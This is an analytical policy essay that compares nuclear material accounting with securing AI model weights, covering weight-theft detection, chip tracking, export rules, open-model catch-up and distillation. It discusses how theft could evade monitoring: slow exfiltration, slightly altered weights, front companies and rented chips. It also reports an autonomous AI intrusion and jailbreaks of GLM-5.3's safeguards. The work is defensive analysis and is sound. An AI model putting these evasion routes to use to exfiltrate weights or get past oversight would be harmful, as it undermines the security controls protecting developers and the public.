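The IAEA also keeps a database of incidents that governments report. It had about 4,400 entries from 1993 to the end of 2024, most of them about things like lost industrial equipment and contaminated scrap metal. About 350 were connected with trafficking or malicious use, and a small share of those involved HEU or plutonium. Governments reported 147 incidents in 2024, three of them probably connected with trafficking or malicious use.

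Accounting contributed very little to these discoveries. The Podolsk plant didn't notice that its uranium was missing, because the missing amount stayed within what its books allowed for normal processing losses. At Sevmorput, the guard noticed the door before anyone noticed the missing fuel. The navy recovered the fuel months later only because the thieves looked for a buyer. For several of the other seizures, no owner has publicly admitted a loss.

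The 18 known cases mostly involve thieves who had no buyer and had to advertise for one, which exposed them to informers and undercover police. Somebody who stole uranium for a group that had already agreed to take it would have been much harder to detect, so 18 is a minimum. But the buyers in the known cases were mostly undercover agents or never appeared, which suggests that few terrorists were trying to buy.

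Even after a seizure, investigators may not know whether more material is missing. The seller in Tbilisi claimed he could supply kilograms more. He may have been lying to raise interest, but without reliable inventory records from the plant that made the uranium, nobody could rule out his claim.

### Detectors at borders

The United States paid for radiation detectors at hundreds of border crossings, ports and airports, many of them in the former Soviet Union. A typical detector is a pair of tall panels, one on each side of a lane. They measure neutrons and gamma rays, a penetrating form of light, as a vehicle passes between them.

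Plutonium is easier to detect than HEU because it gives off neutrons, which few ordinary cargoes do. HEU gives off very few, and most of its gamma rays are weak enough for a modest amount of dense metal to absorb. More sensitive detectors also produce more innocent alarms, because ceramic tiles, cat litter, bananas and people who have recently had certain medical treatments are all slightly radioactive. At a port that handles 10,000 containers a day, a 1% rate of innocent alarms means 100 extra inspections daily. Port staff can reduce that number by raising the alarm threshold, but they could then miss HEU, which is among the weakest sources they are looking for. X-ray images can help because shielding shows up as a suspiciously dense object, but taking and reading them slows traffic.

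A smuggler can also avoid the crossings that have detectors. If detectors cover half of a country's crossings and catch HEU 40% of the time, they stop one in five smugglers who choose a crossing at random and none who know where the detectors are. Bunn says that long borders and heavy legal traffic also make smuggling hard to stop. In 2010 two men took a small amount of HEU by train from Armenia to Georgia. The border detectors missed it, and undercover police caught the men when they tried to sell it.

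Radiation detectors work much better at the gate of a nuclear site than at a border, because few people pass through, none of them has an innocent reason to carry uranium, and guards can search everyone who sets off the alarm. Border detectors might still catch a careless smuggler, but they can't make up for a failure to notice the theft at the source.

### Losing sight of Iran's uranium

Iran's uranium stock shows how a good count can become useless within days. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran then had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, this contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. That fits an estimate, attributed to the agency by Shafaq News, that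 the stock would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

Inspectors last saw Iran's 60% enriched uranium on 10 June 2025, Firstpost reports. The agency withdrew all its staff from Iran by the end of that month, and Iran suspended cooperation in early July. The two sides agreed on terms for inspections in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. Early in 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite pictures of the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of this uranium. It asked to inspect them and Iran refused. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again. By June the agency could give no information on the stock's size, composition or location.

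Little had changed by November. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day, and they still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. On 19 November, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were calling on Iran to let the inspectors back.

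Cameras, seals and regular visits normally give nuclear inspectors confidence that nobody has moved material between counts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this "continuity of knowledge". If it is lost, inspectors have to begin again, which may be impossible for some equipment. After Iran removed monitoring cameras in 2022, the IAEA (2025) concluded that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

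Inspectors can weigh the uranium again if they find it, but a new count may not show what happened to any that is missing. If they returned and found 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. It might be under rubble or in another building. Iran's officials may know where it is, since the strikes disrupted outsiders' records but not necessarily Iran's. If somebody stole from this stock, though, other governments would have to rely on Iran to notice and tell them.

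### What copying changes

Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the accounting equation gives zero whether or not there has been a theft, no matter how precise the measurement is.

A theft can also be finished long before the next periodic check. A trillion weights stored at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which takes about 2.2 hours to send, even over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The same file fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp. Border radiation detectors have no equivalent for weights, because the card gives off no radiation and a file sent over the internet never goes through customs.

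Recovering a stolen model also differs from recovering stolen uranium. If a plant knows that it has lost 3 kg of uranium and police seize 3 kg from the thief, all the missing uranium has been recovered. If police seize a stolen model, they have found one copy, but neither that copy nor the developer's accounts can show how many others exist, so police would have no way of knowing when they had found them all. Suppose the thief made ten copies and police had a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the rest. They would have a 35% chance of finding all ten, and with fifty copies the chance of finding them all would fall to about half a percent.

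Copying gives the defender one advantage. A model generally can't run with half its weights missing, and the thief can't fill the gap with weights from a different model, whereas half the uranium for a bomb is useful to a thief who can get the rest elsewhere. A developer that notices a transfer in its first hour and cuts it off may therefore lose very little.

### Leaks that came to light

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on an internet forum for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then too many people had them. Within a couple of weeks, programmers had the smallest version running on ordinary laptops.

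The French developer Mistral had a similar experience in January 2024, when one of its models appeared online under another name. Users noticed how good it was and how closely its answers resembled those of a Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model, and said that the leaked copy carried a watermark. A watermark can help trace a leak, but it didn't get the model back.

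In both cases the leaker published the weights, so nobody needed a sophisticated system to detect the leak. A group that wanted a model for an attack would have strong reason to keep it private. The known leaks are therefore a biased sample, just as the known nuclear thefts overrepresent thieves who went looking for buyers.

When a company that hosts other people's models is breached, less obvious losses can be slow to emerge. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. Its first notice reported no unauthorised access to customers' models (林, *警惕AI資安風險*, 2026). On 9 November the company confirmed that the intruders had reached some customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). It took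 about a month to establish that weights were involved, even though it already knew about the break-in and had hired outside investigators.

Intruders had also reached Fireworks AI's development machines on 24 October, through a cloud provider. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed the first attack on a criminal group that was after money. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, says the aim was to steal access to models and resell it. The weights may have been incidental to that aim, and no public information suggests that they belonged to a frontier model.

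No frontier developer had publicly confirmed a theft of its weights by early December 2026. That September, US agencies had warned about distillation, which doesn't require a copy of the weights (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

This clean record is only mildly reassuring. Suppose someone initially sees a 20% chance that a thief has taken a frontier model, and thinks one such theft in four would have become public by now. Hearing of none should lower the 20% only to about 16%. If nine thefts in ten became public, hearing of none should lower it to about 2%. Better detection would therefore help governments even in years when nobody steals anything, because they could trust the absence of reported thefts.

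### What a developer can watch

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so a developer has to watch for the act of copying or for the copy being used. Monitoring outgoing data is the closest equivalent to a detector at the gate of a nuclear site. If a data centre normally sends customers 500 gigabytes a day, give or take 25, an extra terabyte in one day would be obvious. An alarm on daily totals could miss the same terabyte spread over 40 days, since it would add only 25 gigabytes a day. A running total would do better, because random variation over 40 days adds up to only about 160 gigabytes and an excess of 1,000 would stand out.

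This is the same statistical problem as slow theft from a plutonium plant, and it has the same weakness, because the developer has to know how much traffic is normal. If business grew by 5%, that would also add 25 gigabytes a day. Unlike a plutonium plant, though, a developer can record the exact size of every answer it sends and compare the total with what the network carried. The two figures won't match exactly, because networks add some data of their own, but the comparison removes most of the uncertainty about customer demand. It wouldn't reveal data hidden inside the answers, or somebody walking out with a disk.

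Access records cover some of those gaps by showing who opened the weights, from which machine, and whether they had a reason to. But if 200 employees each open a protected file five times a day and software flags 1% of those events as unusual, the security team has ten alerts to investigate every day, nearly all of them false alarms. Staff who see hundreds of these a month may start to ignore them, as the guards at Oak Ridge did. A decoy file that nobody has any reason to open produces far fewer false alarms. The records also need to be kept on a separate system, so that an intruder who reaches the weights can't erase the evidence.

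The speed of attacks also matters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion at the company, which hosts a large public collection of AI models. An autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack, and the company detected and analysed it largely with AI of its own. The company found that the intruder had reached internal datasets and credentials, but it saw no sign of tampering with public models. If attackers and defenders both work at the speed of AI systems, a team that reads its access records once a week will mostly learn of attacks after they are over.

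Signs that stolen weights are being used elsewhere come last and are the least dependable. A developer can look for services whose answers resemble its own model's, and police can look for people offering stolen weights for sale. These methods can catch a thief who wants money or attention, but are unlikely to find one who runs the model privately. By the time they find anyone, more copies probably exist.

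Discovering a theft late still has some value. If a developer tells the government that a model able to find software flaws has been stolen, software companies can use their own models to find and fix the flaws first. If the danger is biological, public health agencies can prepare too. They lose time to do this if the developer hides the theft to avoid alarming its customers and investors. A rule requiring prompt, confidential notice to the government would reduce the temptation to hide it, because the developer could give the warning without making the theft public.

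## Tracking chips as a barrier after weights are stolen

Someone who has copied a model's weights still needs chips to run them. Chips, like uranium, are physical objects that a government can count and withhold. The protection this gives depends mainly on how many chips the thief needs.

### How many chips a stolen model needs

A model answers at a useful speed only if its weights sit in the fast memory attached to the chips. A trillion-weight model needs 1,000 gigabytes of it. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, and a standard server holds eight H200s, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. The model therefore fits in one server, leaving only 128 gigabytes for the text it is working on. The same model needs at least 13 of the older H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, but only four of the newer B300s, which have 288. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues allowed for a few dozen chips, and a model several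 times larger would still need that many.

A full H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as three or four electric ovens, so it would not show up on a satellite image or stand out in a power company's records. Larger uses need far more power. The table assumes that one server produces 500 words a second in total, and that each user or agent (a copy of the model working through a task on its own) needs 10 words a second.

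| What the thief wants to do | H200 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy for up to 50 users or agents at a time | 8 | 10 kilowatts |
| Run 1,000 agents at a time | 160 | 200 kilowatts |
| Serve 50,000 users at a time | 8,000 | 10 megawatts |
| Train a successor | 20,000 or more, for months | 25 megawatts or more |

Even one server would help an attacker a lot, since at 500 words a second it writes 43 million words a day. Chip controls therefore do much more to limit the scale of misuse than to prevent a single use. If they stopped every group that wanted a thousand servers but only one in twenty of the groups that wanted one, they would cut the danger of a small attack by only 5%.

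### A much larger and looser stock

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that campaigns for tighter export controls, estimates American chip output for 2026 at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents. This unit measures processing power, so the figure doesn't exactly match the number of chips. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, gave the estimate to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, when he also argued for tighter controls (Feith, 2026).

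A single year's chip output could run about 1.7 million copies of the trillion-weight model, at four B300s per copy. A thief needs enough chips for only one copy, or one part in 1.7 million of that output, whereas a significant quantity of uranium is about one part in 50,000 of the world's highly enriched uranium (HEU). Cloud companies can also buy the chips, but not the HEU, which governments own.

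The United States doesn't control the whole supply of chips either. The same think tank expects the Chinese company Huawei to make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. That is only 1 to 2% of American output, a large disadvantage in a race to train the best model, but even the low end would be enough to run more than 15,000 copies of a stolen model.

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a government that loses some has to worry about it almost indefinitely. Companies, by contrast, commonly write off AI servers over five or six years. This rapid ageing helps in a contest between states, because smuggled chips soon fall behind the newest hardware. It helps much less against someone who has stolen a model, since an old chip that still works will run the model as fast as it did when new. Ageing chips also end up on the second-hand market.

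### What has leaked so far

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle figure is about 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power for AI, according to Feith. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, which shows how little outsiders can see of the smuggling.

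If each copy of the trillion-weight model needs two eight-chip H100 servers, the low estimate of smuggled chips is still enough for 18,000 copies. The uranium in the known thefts from the 1990s and 2000s adds up to a third of one significant quantity. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the chip estimate covers all smuggling and the uranium total covers only detected thefts, but undetected thefts could hardly make up a difference this large.

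In March 2026 a federal indictment accused a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker and one of Nvidia's biggest customers, of taking part in a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $300,000 per server, that would be more than 8,000 servers. If the charge is true, exporters got thousands of servers past the controls, and a terrorist group would need only one.

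Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China in this way. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. This was his first public admission of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. Huang said the smuggling happened somewhere after Nvidia's sale to the computer makers, and maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

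### Licences, inventories and inspections

To get an export licence, a seller must name the buyer before shipping, and the government can refuse. The licence identifies the declared buyer, but not where the chips go afterwards. Licensing also covers only the buyers that the rules specify. Feith describes a gap that apparently opened in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing one set of rules without replacing it. Chinese firms still couldn't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in China, but their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could buy servers containing them. A year later, the Commerce Department said that such sales needed a licence.

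Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at an American server company who complains that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now face more of them. He would accept the extra checks if they helped get the equipment to the right people.

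An inventory tracks each chip after its first sale by recording its serial number and every later owner. If the records are complete, a government that seizes a smuggled chip can look up its last declared owner, which it can't do with a copied file. But owners report their own holdings, and one who has secretly sold a server will keep listing it, so someone has to check in person that the listed chips are still there.

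Nvidia's own visits gave it one useful warning, when a customer refused an inspection. Huang told senators that the company grew suspicious of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which it denies.

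Inspectors who do get in can rarely check everything. Suppose a data centre declares 2,000 servers but has secretly sold 20 of them. An inspector who picks 100 at random has a 5% chance of picking any particular missing server, so the chance of finding at least one gap is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the owner has sold only one server, the chance is 5%, and the inspector would have to check 1,900 to raise it to 95%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch an owner who sells many servers to a Chinese data centre, but will probably miss one who sells a single server to a terrorist cell.

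*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal training, points out that the bill does not require its "periodic" audits to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date could move incriminating equipment out beforehand, or borrow servers to fill the gaps.

### Location checks by signal delay

Timing a chip's replies can also help show where it is. In the usual design, a trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres of cable away. A trusted computer in Singapore could confirm that a chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, is not in Beijing, about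 4,500 kilometres away, because a reply from Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds.

A fast reply can show that a chip is near, because the signal can't travel faster than light. But a congested network can easily delay a reply, so a slow one is a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling. The check also fails if somebody extracts the chip's key and answers from another machine.

A chip's failure to respond is harder to interpret. If a company monitors 100,000 chips and 1% are switched off or under repair at any time, 1,000 of them won't respond. Eight stolen chips would raise that number by less than 1%, so they could go unnoticed, like a small theft from a plutonium plant.

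A location test that places a chip only within several hundred kilometres is also too imprecise to detect local theft. It can't distinguish a licensed data centre in Kuala Lumpur from a rented building across the street, and it doesn't show who is using the chip or which model is running on it.

Nvidia already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, which estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require specialist AI cloud firms outside the United States to use the tool. Martin reports that it monitors more than 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the estimated American output for 2026 alone. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it.

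### Authorisation and disposal

Governments can use licences, inspections and location checks to detect a problem, but none of these stops a chip from working. Periodic authorisation would, because the chip would shut down or slow drastically unless it received a new digital permit every 30 days, say. If the owner reported a theft, the issuer would refuse the next permit. A thief who stole the chip at a random point in the cycle could use it for 15 days on average. That is far too short to train a frontier model, but it might be long enough for a small group to get what it wants from a stolen model.

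This lets whoever issues the permits shut down other people's computers. A lost signing key or a software fault could stop computers at hospitals and banks as well as the thief's, and foreign buyers would have good reason to dislike depending on Washington for a permit every month. Chips already in use may lack the secure hardware this requires, so the measure would not cover all chips until owners replaced the old ones.

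The disposal of obsolete chips also needs to be verified. Hendrycks and colleagues class this among the open-ended problems that need continuing attention, whereas they treat adding location checks to a chip's built-in software as a well-defined technical task. An inspector can read a chip's internal key, compare it with the inventory and watch a machine crush the chip. This shows that a listed chip has been destroyed, but not that the inventory was complete. If a data centre retires 20,000 chips and 1% are diverted to dealers, the buyers get 200 chips, enough for 25 servers.

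### Where the law stands

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose between several methods, including site audits and location signals, so the law might require much less than automatic tracking.

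Chipmakers disagree, at least in public, about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But Fleet Intelligence is strong evidence that the basic method is possible.

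As of 5 December 2026 the bill was not law, but negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On the day Huang testified, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

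### Renting instead of smuggling

A thief can rent chips to run the stolen weights. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month, including electricity. The chips stay where their licence requires, so an inventory, an inspection or a location check wouldn't detect the misuse.

The US government has begun to regulate chip rental, with China in mind. At the hearing, Scott complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions this way. The rule requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre providing a "significant"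 amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as 15,840 units. The threshold is about 757 H200s, or 94 full servers. A group running one copy of a stolen model would use about 1% of that. If the group rented through a company registered in Germany, for example, with no Chinese parent, the rule would not apply however many chips it rented.

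Cloud providers could screen small customers more closely. Before letting anyone rent a full server for more than a day, a provider could confirm the person's identity, find out who owns the company and who is paying, and compare the names with sanctions lists. It could also link accounts that belong to the same customer, so that nobody could stay under a limit by opening several accounts. Suppose 10,000 customers a year each rent a server for a month, and each check costs $50. The checks would cost $500,000 against $175 million in revenue, or about 0.3%.

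A careful group would use a front company whose paperwork raises no suspicion, and it needs only one provider that doesn't look closely. Resale makes this easier because, although each firm can check the next one down, a single careless reseller can give the group access. When a senator asked Huang about companies that rent out computing power on Nvidia's chips, he said the end users are not his customers and called identifying them "a real problem for the world".

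Providers could also look for the stolen file. A developer that knew of a theft could send them a fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights, to compare with what customers upload. The fingerprint would match only an exact copy, so a thief could avoid detection by altering the weights slightly. Providers would also have to examine data that honest customers expect them to leave alone. Authorities can stop a group faster if it rents chips, because a provider can cut off a suspicious customer in seconds, while police have to find a server that the group owns.

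### China and the small group

Most of these policies make more sense against China than against a thief with one server. If smuggled chips are a third of China's computing power for AI, halving the smuggling would have left China with about a sixth less, which is a real gain in a contest over who has more computing power. But on Epoch's low estimate, the remaining smuggled chips could still have run 9,000 copies of the trillion-weight model, so a group that could buy from the smugglers would hardly be affected.

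American policy on older chips follows the same logic. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, although Feith says none had arrived by April 2026. Huang defends selling older generations, which a government could reasonably allow if it aimed to stay ahead, but eight H200s would be as worrying as the newest chip if it aimed to prevent anyone from running stolen weights. The November rule also formally removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Export law has therefore become stricter about hardware while dropping a category for model weights, which a terrorist group would most need to steal.

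Against a small group, the useful measures are more ordinary: identity checks on people who rent or buy even one server, records of second-hand sales, and a duty to report missing machines within days. These would work best soon after a known theft, when providers have a reason to check new customers closely, but they would miss a group that already had its server. A pariah state that wanted thousands of chips would face many of the same obstacles as a Chinese buyer, and a location check that can show a chip is not in Beijing can usually show that it is not in Pyongyang either.

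## Allowing for dangerous capability that arrives without theft

Guarding fissile material can be enough to stop a terrorist bomb because a group can get the material only by stealing it, buying it or receiving it from a government. All four routes in Bunn's 2006 model start from an existing stock. If anyone could order highly enriched uranium (HEU) by post, the model's estimate of the chance of an attack within ten years would rise from 29% to 86%, with its other inputs unchanged, and better security around existing stocks would make no difference.

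With AI, a group can get a dangerous capability without stealing the guarded weights. Another developer may publish an equally capable model, perhaps after training it on the guarded model's answers. Training may also become cheap enough for the group to build its own model. Suppose that within five years terrorists have a 20% chance of getting some capability by theft and, independently, a 60% chance of getting it in one of these other ways. The overall chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4, or 68%, and perfect security would lower it only to 60%.

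If open-weight models will match today's best closed model in six months, a thief who steals that model today gets its capabilities six months before they are freely available. Even perfect security can delay the thief's access to those capabilities by at most six months.

### The gap between closed and open models

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests of ability, according to Edwards and Emberson (2026) in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The gap is longer for hacking. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) found in October that the top open model matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months before.

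The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar figure in July with its own tests. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on the short tasks, the best open model matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on the network, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

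These figures could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the original, which would exaggerate the gap. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, whereas a determined attacker would. Half a year is a reasonable working figure for hacking. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for biology, and AISI warns against assuming that its result carries over.

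### GLM-5.3

The top open model in Lee and Barry's comparison is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Z.ai trained it to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The result worried the company enough that it withheld the weights in August while selected security partners tested the model. Two weeks later it released them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

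Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. In April it had decided not to release its Mythos Preview model to the public, because the model could build complete exploits without human help. Exploits are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor scored zero. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

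An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the view that open models are dangerous, but others have reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's abilities. Earlier in September, a US government testing centre rated it the most capable open model at hacking. The security firm Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

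Fasano and colleagues also tested the model's safeguards, meaning its training to refuse harmful requests. Simple techniques got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Users who run an open model themselves can get around even robust safeguards, as CAISI, the American testing centre, pointed out about the previous version. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

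Anthropic kept Mythos Preview's weights to itself, but less than five months later anyone could download a model that was about as good at building exploits. Thieves who took the weights in April would have had this capability months before the public did, which would have been a serious but temporary danger.

By early October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued this weakened the case for banning open models. But five or six weeks is a short time to judge by, and private use of a model is hard to trace.

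### Learning from a guarded model's answers

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is often legitimate. Helen Toner (2026), a Georgetown University researcher who used to sit on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that large developers routinely distil their own best models into smaller, cheaper ones. Google makes its Flash models this way. Academics also distil commercial models in their research.

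In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale against the developers' wishes. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and collected billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They reached the models partly through a grey market of resellers that hide where requests come from. Earlier disclosures, in February, involved over 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security.

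DeepSeek collected worked examples of reasoning, legal work and carrying out tasks independently, while Moonshot AI targeted software engineering and mathematics. The agencies believe that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and has greatly reduced the time and money they need to train a leading model.

China's embassy had dismissed a similar White House accusation in April as "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*). The agencies' account also contains a dating error, because it places DeepSeek's collection between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the sources. The general accusation doesn't depend on these details, but the error is a reason for some caution about the listed models and dates.

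An April White House memo said that models distilled from another model's answers "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can look comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) quotes the memo in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* and replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, citing the hacking ability of an earlier Z.ai model. The three agencies don't put a figure on how much of a model can be reproduced from its answers.

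The volumes suggest that distillation is a supplement to ordinary training, even if a very valuable one. Developers train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens, so ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. The company still needs a data centre and its own capable model to build on. GLM-5.3 also got at least some of its hacking skill from practice, which Z.ai could have given it without any answers from Claude.

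A terrorist group can't do any of this itself. Distillation helps terrorists indirectly, when a company that has distilled a guarded model publishes the result. The agencies want developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and slightly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. If these measures worked, open models would take longer to catch up with closed ones, but the measures wouldn't slow a company that can train a model in the skill without distillation.

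### When a group could afford its own model

Even if nobody published anything, training would keep getting cheaper. Suppose a model costs C to train today, a group can spend B, and the cost of training an equally capable model falls by a factor of r every year. The number of years until the group can afford one is

T = log(C / B) / log(r)

A model that costs $1 billion to train has to become a hundred times cheaper before a group with $10 million can afford it. That takes 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year, and 2 years if it falls tenfold.

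Real estimates cover about the same range. Researchers at Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Some recent models suggest a faster fall. In Edwards and Emberson's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 142 on their index. Z.ai's GLM-4.7, released ten months later, took 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than a seventh as many, and scores 145. That is a factor of about 11.5 a year.

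That pair probably exaggerates the speed. A DeepSeek model had already scored 142 in May 2025 with about 4 × 10^24 operations, so most of the saving came within three months, and then the gains stopped. Part of the saving may only reflect the difference between a developer with plenty of chips and one that had to economise. Distillation also hides some of the cost. The three agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data taken from American models.

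Assuming that cost falls in line with computing, a model that costs $1 billion today would come within reach after this many years:

| The group's budget | Cost falls 2.8-fold a year | Cost falls 11.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| $10 million | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| $1 million | 6.7 | 2.8 |

The top row is conceivable, since by most accounts the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 had assets in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But a group would also need engineers who know how to train a model and enough chips to do it, so an estimate of the wait based on money alone is too short. The lower rows matter less in practice, because some company is likely to publish an equally good model years before a small group could train one.

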